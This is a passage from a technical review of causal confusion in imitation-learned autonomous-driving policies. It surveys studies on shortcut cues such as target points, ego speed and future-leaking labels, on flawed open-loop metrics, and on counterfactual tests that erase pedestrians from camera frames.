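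Adding the gaze loss to the mixed data raised the score only from 7.81 to 9.61, and the policy still drove very badly. In this experiment, a policy's overlap with human gaze was a poor guide to how well it drove. The policy with the most overlap could hardly drive at all. The policy that drove best was trained on synthetic gaze, which a program generated by choosing objects from a priority list, and its overlap with human gaze was no better than before fine-tuning.

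The study did not report whether the policy still started moving when the opposing traffic did. Gaze might not remove that cue, because people waiting at a light often watch the cars opposite, and the priority list for synthetic gaze included oncoming vehicles. Drivers can also look at things that do not affect their decisions.

### Deleting road users who made no difference

A more systematic test is to delete other road users from a recording. Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) did this in *Causal Agents*, using Waymo's public dataset of real traffic scenes. Five people examined each 20-second scene and marked every vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian that influenced the recording car. To avoid deleting anyone who mattered, the researchers counted a road user as relevant if at least one of the five had marked it. On average, only 13% of the road users in a scene were relevant.

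The researchers then tested three forecasting models, MultiPath++, SceneTransformer and Wayformer, which predict a vehicle's path but do not drive it. The models predicted the path of the recording car from the movements of nearby road users, a detailed map and the state of the traffic lights. Each model output six possible paths, and its error was the average distance between the real path and the closest of the six. The irrelevant road users had not affected the real path, so deleting them should have made no difference to the forecast.

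The paper reports a change of 25% to 38%, which is the average amount that the error in individual scenes rose or fell, not the overall loss of accuracy. For MultiPath++, this amount was 0.141 metres, or 37.5% of the original average error. The average error rose only from 0.376 to 0.395 metres, or about 5%, because the forecast improved in 43% of scenes and many of the changes cancelled out.

| Road users deleted | Average change in error, up or down (all models) | Scenes in which the forecast improved (MultiPath++) |
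|---|---|---|
| All relevant ones | 0.145 m | 42.7% |
| All irrelevant ones | 0.131 m | 43.0% |
| As many irrelevant ones as there were relevant ones | 0.051 m | 49.6% |
| All stationary ones | 0.089 m | 51.0% |

When the researchers deleted equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant road users, deleting the relevant ones had nearly three times the effect, so the models had learned something about which road users mattered. But deleting all the irrelevant ones changed the forecasts almost as much as deleting all the relevant ones. The error changed little in most scenes, but in a few it changed by more than a metre, sometimes by as much as 8 metres. In one scene, SceneTransformer stopped predicting the right turn that the car made.

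Roelofs and colleagues suggest several explanations. A model may have learned shortcuts, such as relying on accidental patterns like the number of cars in a distant car park, or using other vehicles instead of the map to work out where the road is. Some forecasts did ignore the road layout once those vehicles were gone. Ordinary distribution shift is another possible explanation, because a street with most of its traffic deleted may look unlike anything in the training data. Deleting only a few irrelevant road users had a much smaller effect, which suggests that the missing traffic accounts for part of the result.

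Training can reduce the sensitivity. When the researchers randomly deleted stationary road users while training one version of MultiPath++, the average change fell from 0.226 to 0.183 metres, and the error on complete scenes fell from 0.900 to 0.819 metres. Larger training sets also helped. The study did not test whether a car using these forecasts would drive differently.

### The driver's braking as a clue to the pedestrian

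Some driving systems have a separate module that predicts whether a pedestrian is about to cross. The module may use the ego vehicle's motion as well as the pedestrian's. *GTransPDM* (2024), for example, describes a model that combines the pedestrian's position and body pose with the ego vehicle's motion. The paper reports accuracies of 92% on PIE and 87% on JAAD, two public datasets filmed from cars.

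A human driver who thinks a pedestrian is about to step out will usually slow down, so a drop in the ego vehicle's speed reveals the driver's prediction. A model trained on recordings of human driving to predict whether pedestrians will cross can score well by detecting the braking and paying little attention to the pedestrian. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) examine the role of ego speed in this problem in *Causal Confusion in Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*.

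An invented example shows how misleading the cue could be. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 encounters with a pedestrian at the kerb, and 300 of the pedestrians cross. The driver slows for 270 of those 300 and for 70 of the 700 who don't cross. The rule "the pedestrian will cross if the car is slowing" is right in 900 cases, or 90%, even though it uses no information about the pedestrian.

Suppose a self-driving car uses this rule, brakes only when it predicts a crossing, and approaches a pedestrian at a steady speed. In the recordings, the driver did not slow for 660 pedestrians, and only 30 of them went on to cross, so the module estimates the probability of a crossing at about 5% and the car keeps going. But the steady speed no longer means that a human has looked at the pedestrian and judged the road safe. If the car's speed has no effect on pedestrians, the true probability is 30%.

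A car's speed does affect pedestrians, because many people step out when they see a car slowing down for them. So part of the correlation is causal and would remain in a self-driving car. The recordings mix this part with the rest, and a model that ignored speed altogether would lose useful information about how pedestrians respond to the car.

*Feature Importance in Pedestrian Intention Prediction* (2024) examined several models with permutation tests, which shuffle the values of one input across examples to see how much the predictions depend on it. It found that the car's own speed and the box marking the pedestrian's position in the image were critical, and that speed could bias the predictions. It proposed replacing speed with the rate at which the distance between the car and the pedestrian changes. This describes the encounter better, but the distance shrinks more slowly when the driver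 brakes, so the new input could still reveal the driver's judgement.

### Steering straight at the next route point

A policy also needs to know which way to go, so in CARLA it often receives a target point, a position in the centre of the lane further along the route. The expert's path always goes through these points, so a policy can predict much of the expert's steering by aiming at the next one.

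Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, discovered this shortcut while trying to explain why some CARLA policies drove better than expected. The policies had trained only on recordings of an expert who stayed in the lane, so their steering errors should have compounded, yet the cars completed most of their routes.

The researchers trained two versions of the TransFuser policy. One received target points about 30 metres apart on average, and the other received only commands such as "turn right at the next junction", which don't specify where the lane is. In two unfamiliar towns, the version with target points completed an average of 84% of each route and never strayed far from it. The version with commands completed 56% and strayed far from the route 0.86 times per kilometre.

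They then forced cars out of their lanes to see how the policies would respond. The planned paths of TransFuser and another policy, LAV, pointed towards the nearest target point. When that point was close, following the path brought the car back to the centre of its lane, which corrected the accumulated error.

The same behaviour is dangerous when the target point is around a bend. If a road runs 15 metres to a right-angled corner and the next target point is 15 metres beyond it, a straight line to that point passes more than 10 metres from the corner, far outside any normal lane. Jaeger and colleagues show night-time scenes in which TransFuser and another policy, TCP, planned paths that tilted towards the target point instead of following the street, and drove into the opposing lane.

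Target points are an unusual wrong cue because they do influence where the expert goes. The policy's mistake is to aim directly at a point on the route, regardless of the road in between. This shortcut often improves driving, so an overall driving score may reward it.

Jaeger and colleagues traced part of the problem to how TransFuser passed information to its planner. The model averaged its internal overhead map into a single summary, which discarded the location of the road, but kept the target point as a precise coordinate. They replaced the averaging with a transformer decoder, which can draw on individual parts of the map. Route completion rose from 84% to 93%, and collisions with stationary objects fell from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometre. These objects stand outside the lanes in CARLA, so fewer collisions with them mean that the car stayed in its lane more often. When they also trained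 the policy on shifted and rotated camera views, the collision rate fell to 0.10.

### What LEAD changed about the route

The new decoder did not remove the shortcut completely. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) still found it in TransFuser++, the improved policy from Jaeger and colleagues' work. If the target point was in the next lane, the car steered aggressively towards it and ignored traffic and obstacles. If the point was far away or in an odd position, such as behind the car on a roundabout, the policy could fail to plan a coherent path. These failures occurred even in clear weather and light traffic, so poor visibility does not explain them.

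Nguyen and colleagues blamed two features of the design. First, a single target point gives too little information about a manoeuvre such as a lane change, while the expert follows a detailed path. Second, TransFuser++ introduced the target point near the end of the network, in a small component that refined the path after the main network had processed the scene. The point therefore strongly influenced steering but interacted little with information about the road.

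They removed the small component and fed the target point in alongside the scene information. The driving score on Longest6 v2, a CARLA benchmark with 36 routes of about 2 kilometres each, rose from 34.1 to 40.7. They then gave the policy the previous, current and next target points and switched to the next point earlier, which raised the score to 42.1. The second gain is small compared with the variation between runs, although the score on Bench2Drive's shorter routes also rose, from 87.3 to 89.3.

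Where the new information enters the network may matter as much as how much of it there is. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024) had earlier given TransFuser++ two target points without the redesign, and the model's score fell from 85 to 82 on a different set of routes.

Weakening the shortcut made most kinds of infraction less common, but the car strayed from its route more often because it no longer snapped back towards the target points. The policy had relied on the shortcut to correct its course and had never learned to recover without it. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their final policy, TransFuser v6, struggles to return after a large deviation.

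Zimmerlin and colleagues describe another failure that may come from the expert's better knowledge of the route. At a construction site, TransFuser++ moved into the oncoming lane to get past and planned to return as long as the cones were in its camera's view. Once they were out of view, it planned to stay in the oncoming lane, and it often hit oncoming traffic. The LiDAR still detected the cones, so the researchers suspect that the policy relied too much on the camera. The expert, PDM-Lite, didn't have this problem because it followed a precomputed path that led back to its own lane.

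### When the cause is missing from the input

PDM-Lite also has privileged information about pedestrians hidden behind parked vehicles. If it brakes before a pedestrian becomes visible, the recording pairs an image of an apparently clear road with braking. Because the pedestrian isn't visible in that image, a policy trained on it can only learn to brake for something that accompanies hidden pedestrians, such as a parked van, or treat the braking as unpredictable.

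This differs from causal confusion in the strict sense. In the brake-lamp example, the pedestrian is visible, so masking the lamp solves the problem, but masking the van would not reveal the pedestrian behind it. Collecting more recordings of the same kind wouldn't help either, as in the earlier example of the imperfect pedestrian detector. The policy may still learn a wrong cue, but the remedy has to change what the policy can see, what the expert does or what the training rewards.

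By default, the expert, PDM-Lite, slowed down early for pedestrians about to enter its path, even if a parked vehicle still hid them. Zimmerlin and colleagues changed it to brake later and more sharply, stopping about 4 metres from the pedestrian, who was more visible by then. Policies trained on the new recordings hit pedestrians about a quarter as often, while the expert's own rate of pedestrian collisions did not change.

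Changing an expert can therefore improve the policies that learn from it without improving the expert's own driving. However, the result doesn't isolate the effect of hidden information, because the adjustment also made the braking more uniform. Zimmerlin and colleagues think the policies benefited from a clear and consistent signal, a pedestrian directly in front of the car. With the original expert, the policies had to learn to brake for pedestrians at many different distances.

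When the expert brakes early, it can also leave a gap in the recordings. In one night-time scene, the car hit a pedestrian who had been barely visible until the headlights reached them a few frames earlier. The expert, PDM-Lite, would have braked sooner, so its recordings would contain few examples of a car still moving fast with a pedestrian that close. Zimmerlin and colleagues suggest that the policy had never learned to brake in that situation.

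### Making the expert drive with the policy's limitations

Nguyen and colleagues extended this approach to the expert's whole driving style. Their modified version of PDM-Lite, called LEAD, ignores road users outside the policy's camera view and accounts for darkness and bad weather when deciding which ones are visible. It responds only to traffic lights that are visible to the camera. Because speed-limit signs are often out of view, it keeps to the typical speed of nearby traffic when that is below the limit.

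Other changes deal with information that the policy can only estimate. PDM-Lite has access to the exact speed and acceleration of every vehicle, so it can safely pull out through a small gap in traffic. A policy that estimates those speeds from its sensors may misjudge the same gap. LEAD therefore leaves more room for oncoming vehicles when turning across their path, brakes for visible hazards nearby and drives more slowly at night and in heavy rain.

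The researchers trained TransFuser++ on equal amounts of driving by each expert, covering the same places.

| Expert that produced the training data | Policy's score, Longest6 v2 | Policy's score, Bench2Drive | Expert's own score, Longest6 v2 | Expert's own score, Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | 22.5 | 83.6 | 73 | 97.0 |
| LEAD | 34.1 | 84.9 | 73 | 96.8 |

The two experts drove almost equally well, but the policy trained on LEAD's driving scored over 50% higher on the long routes. The gain was much smaller on Bench2Drive, whose routes are about 150 metres long. Penalties accumulate along a route, so a lower rate of mistakes makes a bigger difference on a long one. The researchers made all the changes to the expert at once, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gain came from the change involving hidden road users and how much from generally more cautious driving.

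The policy still drove much worse than the expert. TransFuser v6, with more sensors and more training data, reached 62 on Longest6 v2. On much longer routes in a town it hadn't trained on, its normalised driving score was 4.0, compared with 58.5 for the original PDM-Lite. Nguyen and colleagues note that some of their adjustments are specific to CARLA, and that it is unclear whether the approach would work with human demonstrations. Human demonstrations are harder to adjust than a rule-based expert because engineers can't easily stop drivers from using what they see and hear.

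### Human drivers and restricted views

Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues (2024), in *IGDrivSim*, studied the problem in cases where the expert is human. Their example is a car that learns from recordings made in clear weather, when the human driver could see far ahead and drove smoothly at normal speed. In fog, the car should slow down, but the recordings never show anyone doing so. They call this mismatch an imitation gap and say the resulting failure can be seen as a form of causal confounding.

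The fog example also shows why asking the expert for more advice may not help. A common remedy for distribution shift is to let the policy drive, then ask the expert what to do in the situations it reaches. An expert who can see through the fog would still recommend normal speed. Grislain and colleagues therefore distinguish tasks where the policy can succeed by copying the expert from tasks where its poorer view requires it to act differently.

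They first demonstrated the second kind in a maze. The expert could always see the goal and went straight to it, while the policy could see only its immediate surroundings. A good policy with that view would explore, but the expert never had to, so the policy did not learn to explore by cloning it. When the expert had the same restricted view as the policy, cloning worked.

For driving, the researchers used Waymax, a simulator built on Waymo's recordings of real traffic. They trained some policies with a full view of the recorded scene and others with one of five kinds of restricted or noisy view. For each view, they compared cloning alone with cloning plus reinforcement learning, where the reinforcement learning penalised the policy for every moment it overlapped another vehicle or was off the road. The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which the car collided or left the road at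 least once.

| View | Collided, cloning | Collided, with penalties | Left the road, cloning | Left the road, with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 22.2% | 21.2% | 7.8% | 6.7% |
| Noise in the car's own position | 22.3% | 20.9% | 8.7% | 7.3% |
| Other vehicles hidden at random | 23.0% | 21.7% | 8.0% | 6.9% |
| Circle with a 6-metre radius | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.7% | 4.5% |
| Circle with a 4-metre radius | 24.3% | 24.3% | 7.2% | 4.3% |
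| Cone extending 4 metres | 25.2% | 24.7% | 8.3% | 7.0% |

The cloned policies collided more often when their view was restricted, but the increase was small given how severe the restrictions were. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 4 metres in less than a third of a second. Fewer cars left the road under two of the restrictions. The policies also drove poorly with a full view, colliding in more than a fifth of scenarios.

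Grislain and colleagues argue that the benefit of the penalties shows an imitation gap, even with the full view, because a human driver can use information missing from the recordings, such as the sound of a horn. But the penalties also gave the policy practice at controlling the car, which would help with ordinary distribution shift. If the gap were the main reason for the benefit, the penalties should have prevented more collisions with a narrower view. They prevented fewer with the two 4-metre views than with the full view.

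The cone-shaped view provides better evidence. With that view, the penalties moved the policy's path further from the human driver's but reduced the share of time it spent overlapping another vehicle from 5.7% to 3.7%. With every other view where the penalties clearly changed the path, they brought it closer to the human driver's. So driving less like the expert appears to have been safer when the view was very restricted.

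### Labels that contain the future

Sometimes even the expert did not have the missing information. Like PlanT 2.0, many policies learn to predict the car's path over the next few seconds, so their training labels come from later in the recording. If a car is waiting at a red light that turns green one second later, a two-second label already shows the car setting off. The driver is still braking and does not know exactly when the light will change, but the label trains the policy to go while the light is red.

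In *Event-Aware Relabeling for Addressing Future Leakage in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Chang, Kim and colleagues call this future leakage and argue that it causes causal confusion. If a policy can reduce its training error by guessing when the light will change, any cue that tends to come shortly before the change becomes useful. For example, cross traffic usually stops just before the light turns green, so a policy that relied on this could set off too early if the cross traffic stopped for another reason.

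The researchers corrected the labels instead of the policy. Their program looked for moments when a relevant light changed to green, or when a stationary car switched from sustained braking to acceleration. It then relabeled a fixed period before each of these moments so that the car stayed still with the brake fully applied.

They tested the method in MORAI, a simulator that models Korean roads, with a policy based on SimLingo. They ran each of ten scenarios three times. The average driving score rose from 72.99 to 87.18, and scores improved in every scenario. This is a gain of about 14 points, or 19%, though the paper reports it as about 14%. In a red-light example, the original policy wavered and tried to accelerate before the light changed, while the policy trained on corrected labels stayed still.

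The overall gain is harder to attribute to traffic lights. One of the largest improvements, from 73.15 to 98.33, came in a scenario that the paper describes only as roundabout driving, and the score for lane keeping and car following rose from 86.67 to 100. Relabelling every change from braking to acceleration may have helped in these scenarios too, but the paper does not break the scores down by type of mistake. It also does not compare several training runs, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

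The second detection rule may have a drawback. If the car ahead has already moved off, the driver has a visible reason to start, so a label that shows the driver starting is correct. Changing that label to full braking removes a useful example and strengthens the link between being stationary and staying stationary, which could make the inertia problem worse. Chang and colleagues do not report how often their cars failed to restart.

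## Why average scores miss the fault, and tests that find it

Researchers found many of the faults described so far by examining particular scenes. The usual scores average over thousands of recorded moments, and in most of them a car that carries on as before does the right thing.

The earlier comparison between copying and responding to the road showed that the moments when the two differ have little effect on a count of wrong actions. They can also have little effect on an average distance error, even though each missed braking produces a large error. Suppose a planner is tested on predicting where the car will be in three seconds, using 1,000 recorded moments with the car travelling at 10 metres per second. In five of them, the driver is about to brake for a pedestrian at 3 metres per second squared. Planner A predicts that the car will keep moving as it is now. Its error is 0.5 metres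 in the ordinary moments and 13.5 metres in the five braking moments, which averages 0.565 metres. Planner B brakes for pedestrians in time but is slightly less precise, with an error of 0.6 metres in every moment. Planner A gets the better score, although on the road it would not brake for any of the five pedestrians.

Counting collisions helps a little. Software can check whether each plan overlaps the recorded position of another road user. Planner A would fail that check at up to five moments, or 0.5% of the test.

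### Planning without looking at the road

In 2023, researchers commonly compared end-to-end planners on nuScenes, which has about 1,000 scenes recorded in Boston and Singapore. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023), Zhai, Feng and colleagues tested how much of the score depended on perception by leaving it out. Their small neural network, AD-MLP, received only 21 numbers, with no camera images or LiDAR data. The numbers described the car's last four positions and headings, its velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight.

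AD-MLP's path was on average 0.29 metres from the human driver's, compared with 0.37 metres for the camera-based planner VAD. AD-MLP's collision rate was slightly higher, 0.19% against 0.14%, but the difference amounts to two or three of the 4,819 test samples. The collision check was also crude. It divided the road into half-metre squares and counted about 2% of the human drivers' own paths as collisions. Zhai and colleagues called AD-MLP an "impractical toy" that could not drive a real car, and presented it as evidence against the test.

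Two of AD-MLP's inputs gave it more help than a speedometer would. The past positions came from a human driver, so they reflected the driver's response to the road. The researchers followed the usual practice of basing the command on the car's future path, setting it to "turn left" or "turn right" if the car moved more than 2 metres sideways in the next three seconds. A navigation system could signal a coming junction, but not that the driver was about to swerve around a parked van. Adding the command reduced the error from 0.35 to 0.29 metres.

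In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Li, Yu and colleagues removed the past positions but kept the command. They called the result Ego-MLP and compared it with VAD and UniAD using the same scoring software. They also measured how often a plan crossed the edge of the road, which the usual scores ignored.

| Planner | Average path error | Collision rate | Plans crossing the kerb |
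|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead at the current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP (no images) | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD without the car's own motion | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| UniAD with the car's own motion | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD without the car's own motion | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| VAD with the car's own motion | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| The same, with blank images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |

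Driving straight at the current speed gave a lower path error than either camera-based planner did when it had no information about the car's motion. Li and colleagues classified 73.9% of nuScenes as straight driving, where keeping the current speed and direction is usually enough.

The last row is the most direct evidence that the score hardly depended on the cameras. When the researchers gave VAD blank images, its object detection failed completely, yet its average path error rose by only 9 centimetres. Halving the speed reading while leaving the images intact raised the error to 3.19 metres, close to the figure in Tang and colleagues' test.

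The blank images barely changed VAD's path error, the most widely quoted measure, but they raised its collision rate by more than 60% and its kerb rate by half. VAD was therefore getting something useful from its cameras, although Li and colleagues describe its planning as largely unaffected.

An average can also hide an improvement. Li and colleagues trained their own simple planner to recognise the road map as well. Its collision rate on turns, measured three seconds ahead, fell from 4.84% to 2.05%, but its rate on straight roads rose from 0.92% to 2.20%. Because turns made up only 13% of the test, the overall rate rose from 1.30% to 2.19%, and a reader who saw only that figure would conclude that the map didn't help.

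Optimising a plan for the measured quantities can make it more dangerous. UniAD's final step bends its path away from other road users. This reduced the collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised the share of plans that crossed the kerb from 1.72% to 7.83%.

*End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) defends open-loop tests as fast and useful, and attributes the results to the choice of test data and metrics. The kerb measurements partly support this, because Ego-MLP did worse on them than both VAD and UniAD when those planners also received the car's motion. But even with harder scenes and better metrics, each new prediction still starts from the speed and position that a competent human driver produced.

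### Why the scores part company when the car drives

NAVSIM, a later benchmark built from real recordings, scores a plan by multiplying the results of pass-or-fail checks, such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road, by a weighted average of qualities such as progress and comfort. Because it does not measure the plan's distance from the human driver's path, a planner that stops for a different reason or takes a different safe path can score well.

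*BridgeSim* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planners that did well on such benchmarks could also drive. This simulation platform runs planners trained elsewhere on scenes from several datasets, using the same camera positions and vehicle controls throughout. Other vehicles can replay their recorded paths, react to the car or be set to create dangerous situations. The closed-loop score multiplies the share of the route completed by the average quality of the plans along the way.

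The researchers simulated drives of up to 16 seconds and found that the correlation between open-loop and closed-loop scores fell sharply once a drive lasted longer than the planner's prediction, which covers four seconds in NAVSIM. For the first few seconds, the car is still near the recorded situation in which the open-loop test judged the plan. After that, its position and speed depend mostly on the planner's earlier decisions.

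Zhao and colleagues considered two explanations. The first was that simulated images look different from the real images used in training. When they changed only the source of the images, without letting the car move, the plans became much worse, but correcting the planner's image features reversed most of the decline. They concluded that the second explanation, a mismatch between training and use, was the larger problem. Training rewards a complete path as if the car would follow all of it, but a driving car follows only the beginning and then plans again.

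They tried to correct this without retraining the planners. Each planner proposed several paths, and new software chose among them using an estimate of how well each would turn out:

Q = R_k + γᵏ V(s_{t+k}) − γᴴ V(s_{t+H})

R_k is the reward over the k steps that the car will carry out before planning again. V is the expected reward from a later state, γ (a number below 1) discounts future rewards, and H is the length of the plan. The subtraction removes everything beyond the end of the plan, where the estimate is least reliable. The software also kept the rest of the previous plan unless a new one had a higher value.

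In tests where traffic reacted to the car, this method and the image correction together raised the DiffusionDrive planner's score from 45.3 to 62.7 out of 100. DiffusionDriveV2 improved from 31.9 to 54.0, and another planner, RAP, from 60.0 to 79.1. The planners could evidently propose better paths than the ones they had been choosing.

These results don't measure how much causal confusion contributes to the gap between open-loop and closed-loop scores. A planner that chose paths by extending its current motion would show the same gap, and so would one that responded to the right cues but was never trained to correct its own errors. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) adds a cause unrelated to cues. A planned path can lie close to the human driver's and still contain points that a car's controller cannot follow smoothly.

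Closed-loop scores are averages too. *LaWanle* (2026) notes that tests in scenes reconstructed from real recordings mainly report scores for whole routes. The paper cites a more selective test of 28 kinds of safety-critical events, in which the best of 20 learned policies succeeded in 62% of cases and a rule-based planner in 81%. Choosing dangerous events makes failures easier to find, but to learn whether a policy failed because it ignored the hazard, an engineer has to change the hazard and see whether the plan changes.

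### Removing a pedestrian from a real frame

A counterfactual test does this by running the same scene twice with one element changed. The paired simulator routes with and without cones worked this way, and so did the experiment in which Roelofs and colleagues deleted road users who had made no difference to the driver. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to a pedestrian close to the car's path, who should make a difference. They call their set of tests the Check-Up.

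They took real camera frames and made two altered copies of each. In one copy, they erased the pedestrian and filled the gap with background. In the other, they left the pedestrian in place and darkened the image, reduced its colour, tinted it blue and added noise to make it look like night. They then gave all three versions to the same policy and compared its planned paths for the next 2.5 seconds:

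F = average over t of ‖X_t(original) − X_t(pedestrian removed)‖

I = average over t of ‖X_t(original) − X_t(darkened)‖

X_t is the planned position at time t, sampled every tenth of a second, and the double bars denote the distance between two positions. F measures how far the plan moves because of the pedestrian, and I measures how far it moves because of a change that Yang and colleagues consider irrelevant. If a policy responds to pedestrians but not to lighting, F should be much larger than I.

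The comparison is only useful if the edits worked, so the researchers checked them with a separate object detector. It detected the pedestrian in every original image, in 8.5% of the images after removal, and in 89.9% after darkening. They also filled in patches of empty road to measure how much the editing itself disturbed the plans. This disturbed them 5% to 17% as much as removing a pedestrian did. For policies with several cameras, the researchers used only frames in which the pedestrian was visible to the front camera alone. For the policy with LiDAR, they also deleted the pedestrian's laser points.

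The tests covered six publicly released policies. LTF and DiffusionDrive use a front camera and data on the car's motion, and DiffusionDriveV2 also uses LiDAR. All three learned from nuPlan's recordings of real driving. SimLingo, the language-model-based system from the earlier CARLA tests, learned in simulation. AutoVLA and NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 build on models trained on images and text, and learned to drive from recordings of real driving.

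### How often the plan avoided the pedestrian

A large F can mean that the plan moved towards the pedestrian rather than away. Yang and colleagues therefore counted a response as genuine avoidance only if the pedestrian's presence moved the plan by at least 0.5 metres on average and increased the average clearance by at least 0.5 metres. Where they had a darkened version, F also had to exceed I.

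The first condition is easy to meet. After t seconds, a car braking at a constant b metres per second squared is bt²/2 metres behind where it would have been at constant speed. Over 2.5 seconds, that gap averages about 1.04b metres. A plan that slowed for the pedestrian at only 0.5 metres per second squared, far more gently than an ordinary stop, would pass.

The researchers used 246 scenes from the Singapore part of NAVSIM in which a pedestrian was near the car's path. In most of these scenes the recorded car was standing still, so a plan that didn't react was often correct. To create cases that called for a reaction, they ran each scene again with the speed input set to 4 and then 8 metres per second. Testing six policies on every scene at all three speeds produced 4,428 responses. In 787 of them, the plan made without the pedestrian came within a metre of where the pedestrian went next.

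Only 15 of those 787 responses, or 1.9%, were genuine avoidance. This count is generous because the researchers had no darkened versions at the two artificial speeds, so they could not require F to exceed I there. When the pedestrian was visible, the median plan's clearance increased by at most 3 centimetres for any policy.

The plans that did shift were not reliably safer. Of 121 such responses at the recorded speeds, 43 increased the distance to the pedestrian and 42 reduced it. SimLingo's plans shifted towards the pedestrian 32 times and away 13 times, while DiffusionDrive's rarely shifted but usually did so away from the pedestrian.

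On a second set of frames, from nuScenes, removing the pedestrian changed every policy's plan less, on average, than darkening the image did. The ratio of average F to average I was between 0.23 and 0.47. It rose to between 0.30 and 0.64, still below 1, when the comparison included only images in which the detector had confirmed the edits.

The ratio is harder to interpret than the avoidance count. Darkening changes every pixel while removal changes a small region, and a milder darkening would have produced a higher ratio. Some change in the plan could also be appropriate, since a careful driver may slow down at night. But caution cannot explain why LTF, SimLingo and DiffusionDrive planned to drive 12%, 16% and 37% faster in the darkened images and passed closer to the pedestrian.

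### Short plans that never reach anyone

The Check-Up also compared the length of each policy's plan with the distance the human driver covered. The table gives the ratio of the two for the nuScenes frames, along with the share of plans that hit the pedestrian when the researchers set the speed input to 8 metres per second.

| Policy | Planned distance (human = 1) | F divided by I | Collisions, pedestrian visible | Collisions, pedestrian removed |
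|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.50 | 0.23 | 7.6% | 9.2% |
| LTF | 0.79 | 0.23 | 9.9% | 10.7% |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 3.1% | 6.1% |
| AutoVLA | 1.01 | 0.44 | 32.1% | 29.8% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 1.13 | 0.25 | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| SimLingo | 2.19 | 0.23 | 40.5% | 36.6% |

For the last column, the researchers compared the pedestrian's recorded path with a plan made without seeing the pedestrian. If a policy had been avoiding pedestrians, erasing them should have caused many more collisions. Collision rates changed by less than 4 percentage points for every policy, and fell slightly for AutoVLA and SimLingo.

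DiffusionDrive therefore had few collisions without responding much to pedestrians. Suppose a human driver would cover 20 metres in the next 2.5 seconds and a pedestrian is crossing 12 metres ahead. If a policy plans only half that distance, its plan ends at 10 metres and has no collision, whether or not the policy detected the pedestrian. In a closed-loop drive, the car would follow the start of that plan and then replan from further along the road. If it kept doing this, it could still reach the pedestrian a few seconds later.

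Training a policy to make longer plans, so that it drives at a normal pace, could therefore remove the only thing that had kept its plans clear of pedestrians. Yang and colleagues recommend retesting the policy's response to hazards after any such change.

Plan length does not explain all the differences in the table. Alpamayo planned slightly longer paths than AutoVLA but had about a third as many collisions. DiffusionDriveV2 planned further than DiffusionDrive but had the fewest collisions of all, and its collision rate doubled when the pedestrian disappeared. The evidence of a useful response to the pedestrian is strongest for DiffusionDriveV2, though the numbers are too small to be conclusive.

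The standard scores showed almost none of this. Erasing the pedestrian changed the policies' average path errors by at most 0.07 metres, and three of the six had slightly lower errors afterwards. On NAVSIM, AutoVLA had the highest score across 783 Singapore scenes but came fifth on the 246 with a pedestrian nearby. DiffusionDriveV2 beat DiffusionDrive by 0.652 to 0.535 across all 783, but DiffusionDrive did better when the two drove in BridgeSim, though the scenes were different.

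### How well the Check-Up predicts behaviour elsewhere

Yang and colleagues also tested whether a diagnosis made in one city would hold in another. They registered seven predictions based on 88 frames from Boston, where traffic drives on the right, before analysing 148 frames from Singapore, where it drives on the left. The test covered five policies and excluded Alpamayo 1.5, because NVIDIA released it after they had registered the predictions.

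Four predictions held. Lighting still moved every plan more than the pedestrian did, SimLingo still had the most collisions, and the policies ranked in roughly the same order by plan length and by how much they reacted to pedestrians who required no response. The exact values were less stable, and only 60% fell within the ranges estimated in Boston. The Check-Up may therefore be useful for comparing policies, but it cannot precisely predict how one will behave in a new place.

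The researchers ranked the six policies by how often they kept a safe time gap from pedestrians in the NAVSIM scenes. The usual nuScenes path error had a rank correlation of 0.43 with that order. Another ordinary measure, the rate of planned collisions with pedestrians, had a correlation of 0.81 when computed on nuScenes frames with a pedestrian nearby, almost as high as the 0.83 of the Check-Up's best measure. With six policies these figures are rough, but they support the view that much of the trouble with open-loop scores comes from averaging over scenes in which nothing happens. The edited frames add a way to distinguish a policy that avoids pedestrians from one whose plans merely end before reaching them.

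### What the edited frames leave open

All of these plans are open-loop, so the policies had no chance to react later, when they were closer to the pedestrian, and some might have. Changing the speed input also leaves it inconsistent with the images, which still come from a car that was usually standing still. AutoVLA receives four frames from each camera, so it may have had to reconcile a stationary view with a speed of 8 metres per second. At the recorded speeds, the plan would otherwise have come too close in only 53 responses, and one of those was genuine avoidance. That rate is also 1.9%, but the sample is very small.

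Some policies were tested on images unlike those they were trained on, which weakens the lighting comparison and the collision table. SimLingo had trained only in a simulator, and the three policies trained on nuPlan were given nuScenes frames from a different camera arrangement. This matters less for the 15 avoidance responses out of 787, because the NAVSIM scenes come from the same source as the nuPlan policies' training data, so only SimLingo was outside its training domain.

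The test's largest gap is that it does not identify the cue a policy uses. If removing the pedestrian does not change the plan, the policy is using something else. It might be extending the car's motion, following the lane or copying the vehicle ahead. It might also have failed to recognise the pedestrian, which would be a fault of vision rather than causal confusion. To show that a policy relied on a painted crossing, for instance, the researchers would have to erase the crossing, leave the pedestrian and check whether the plan changed.

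### Auditing a planner one object at a time

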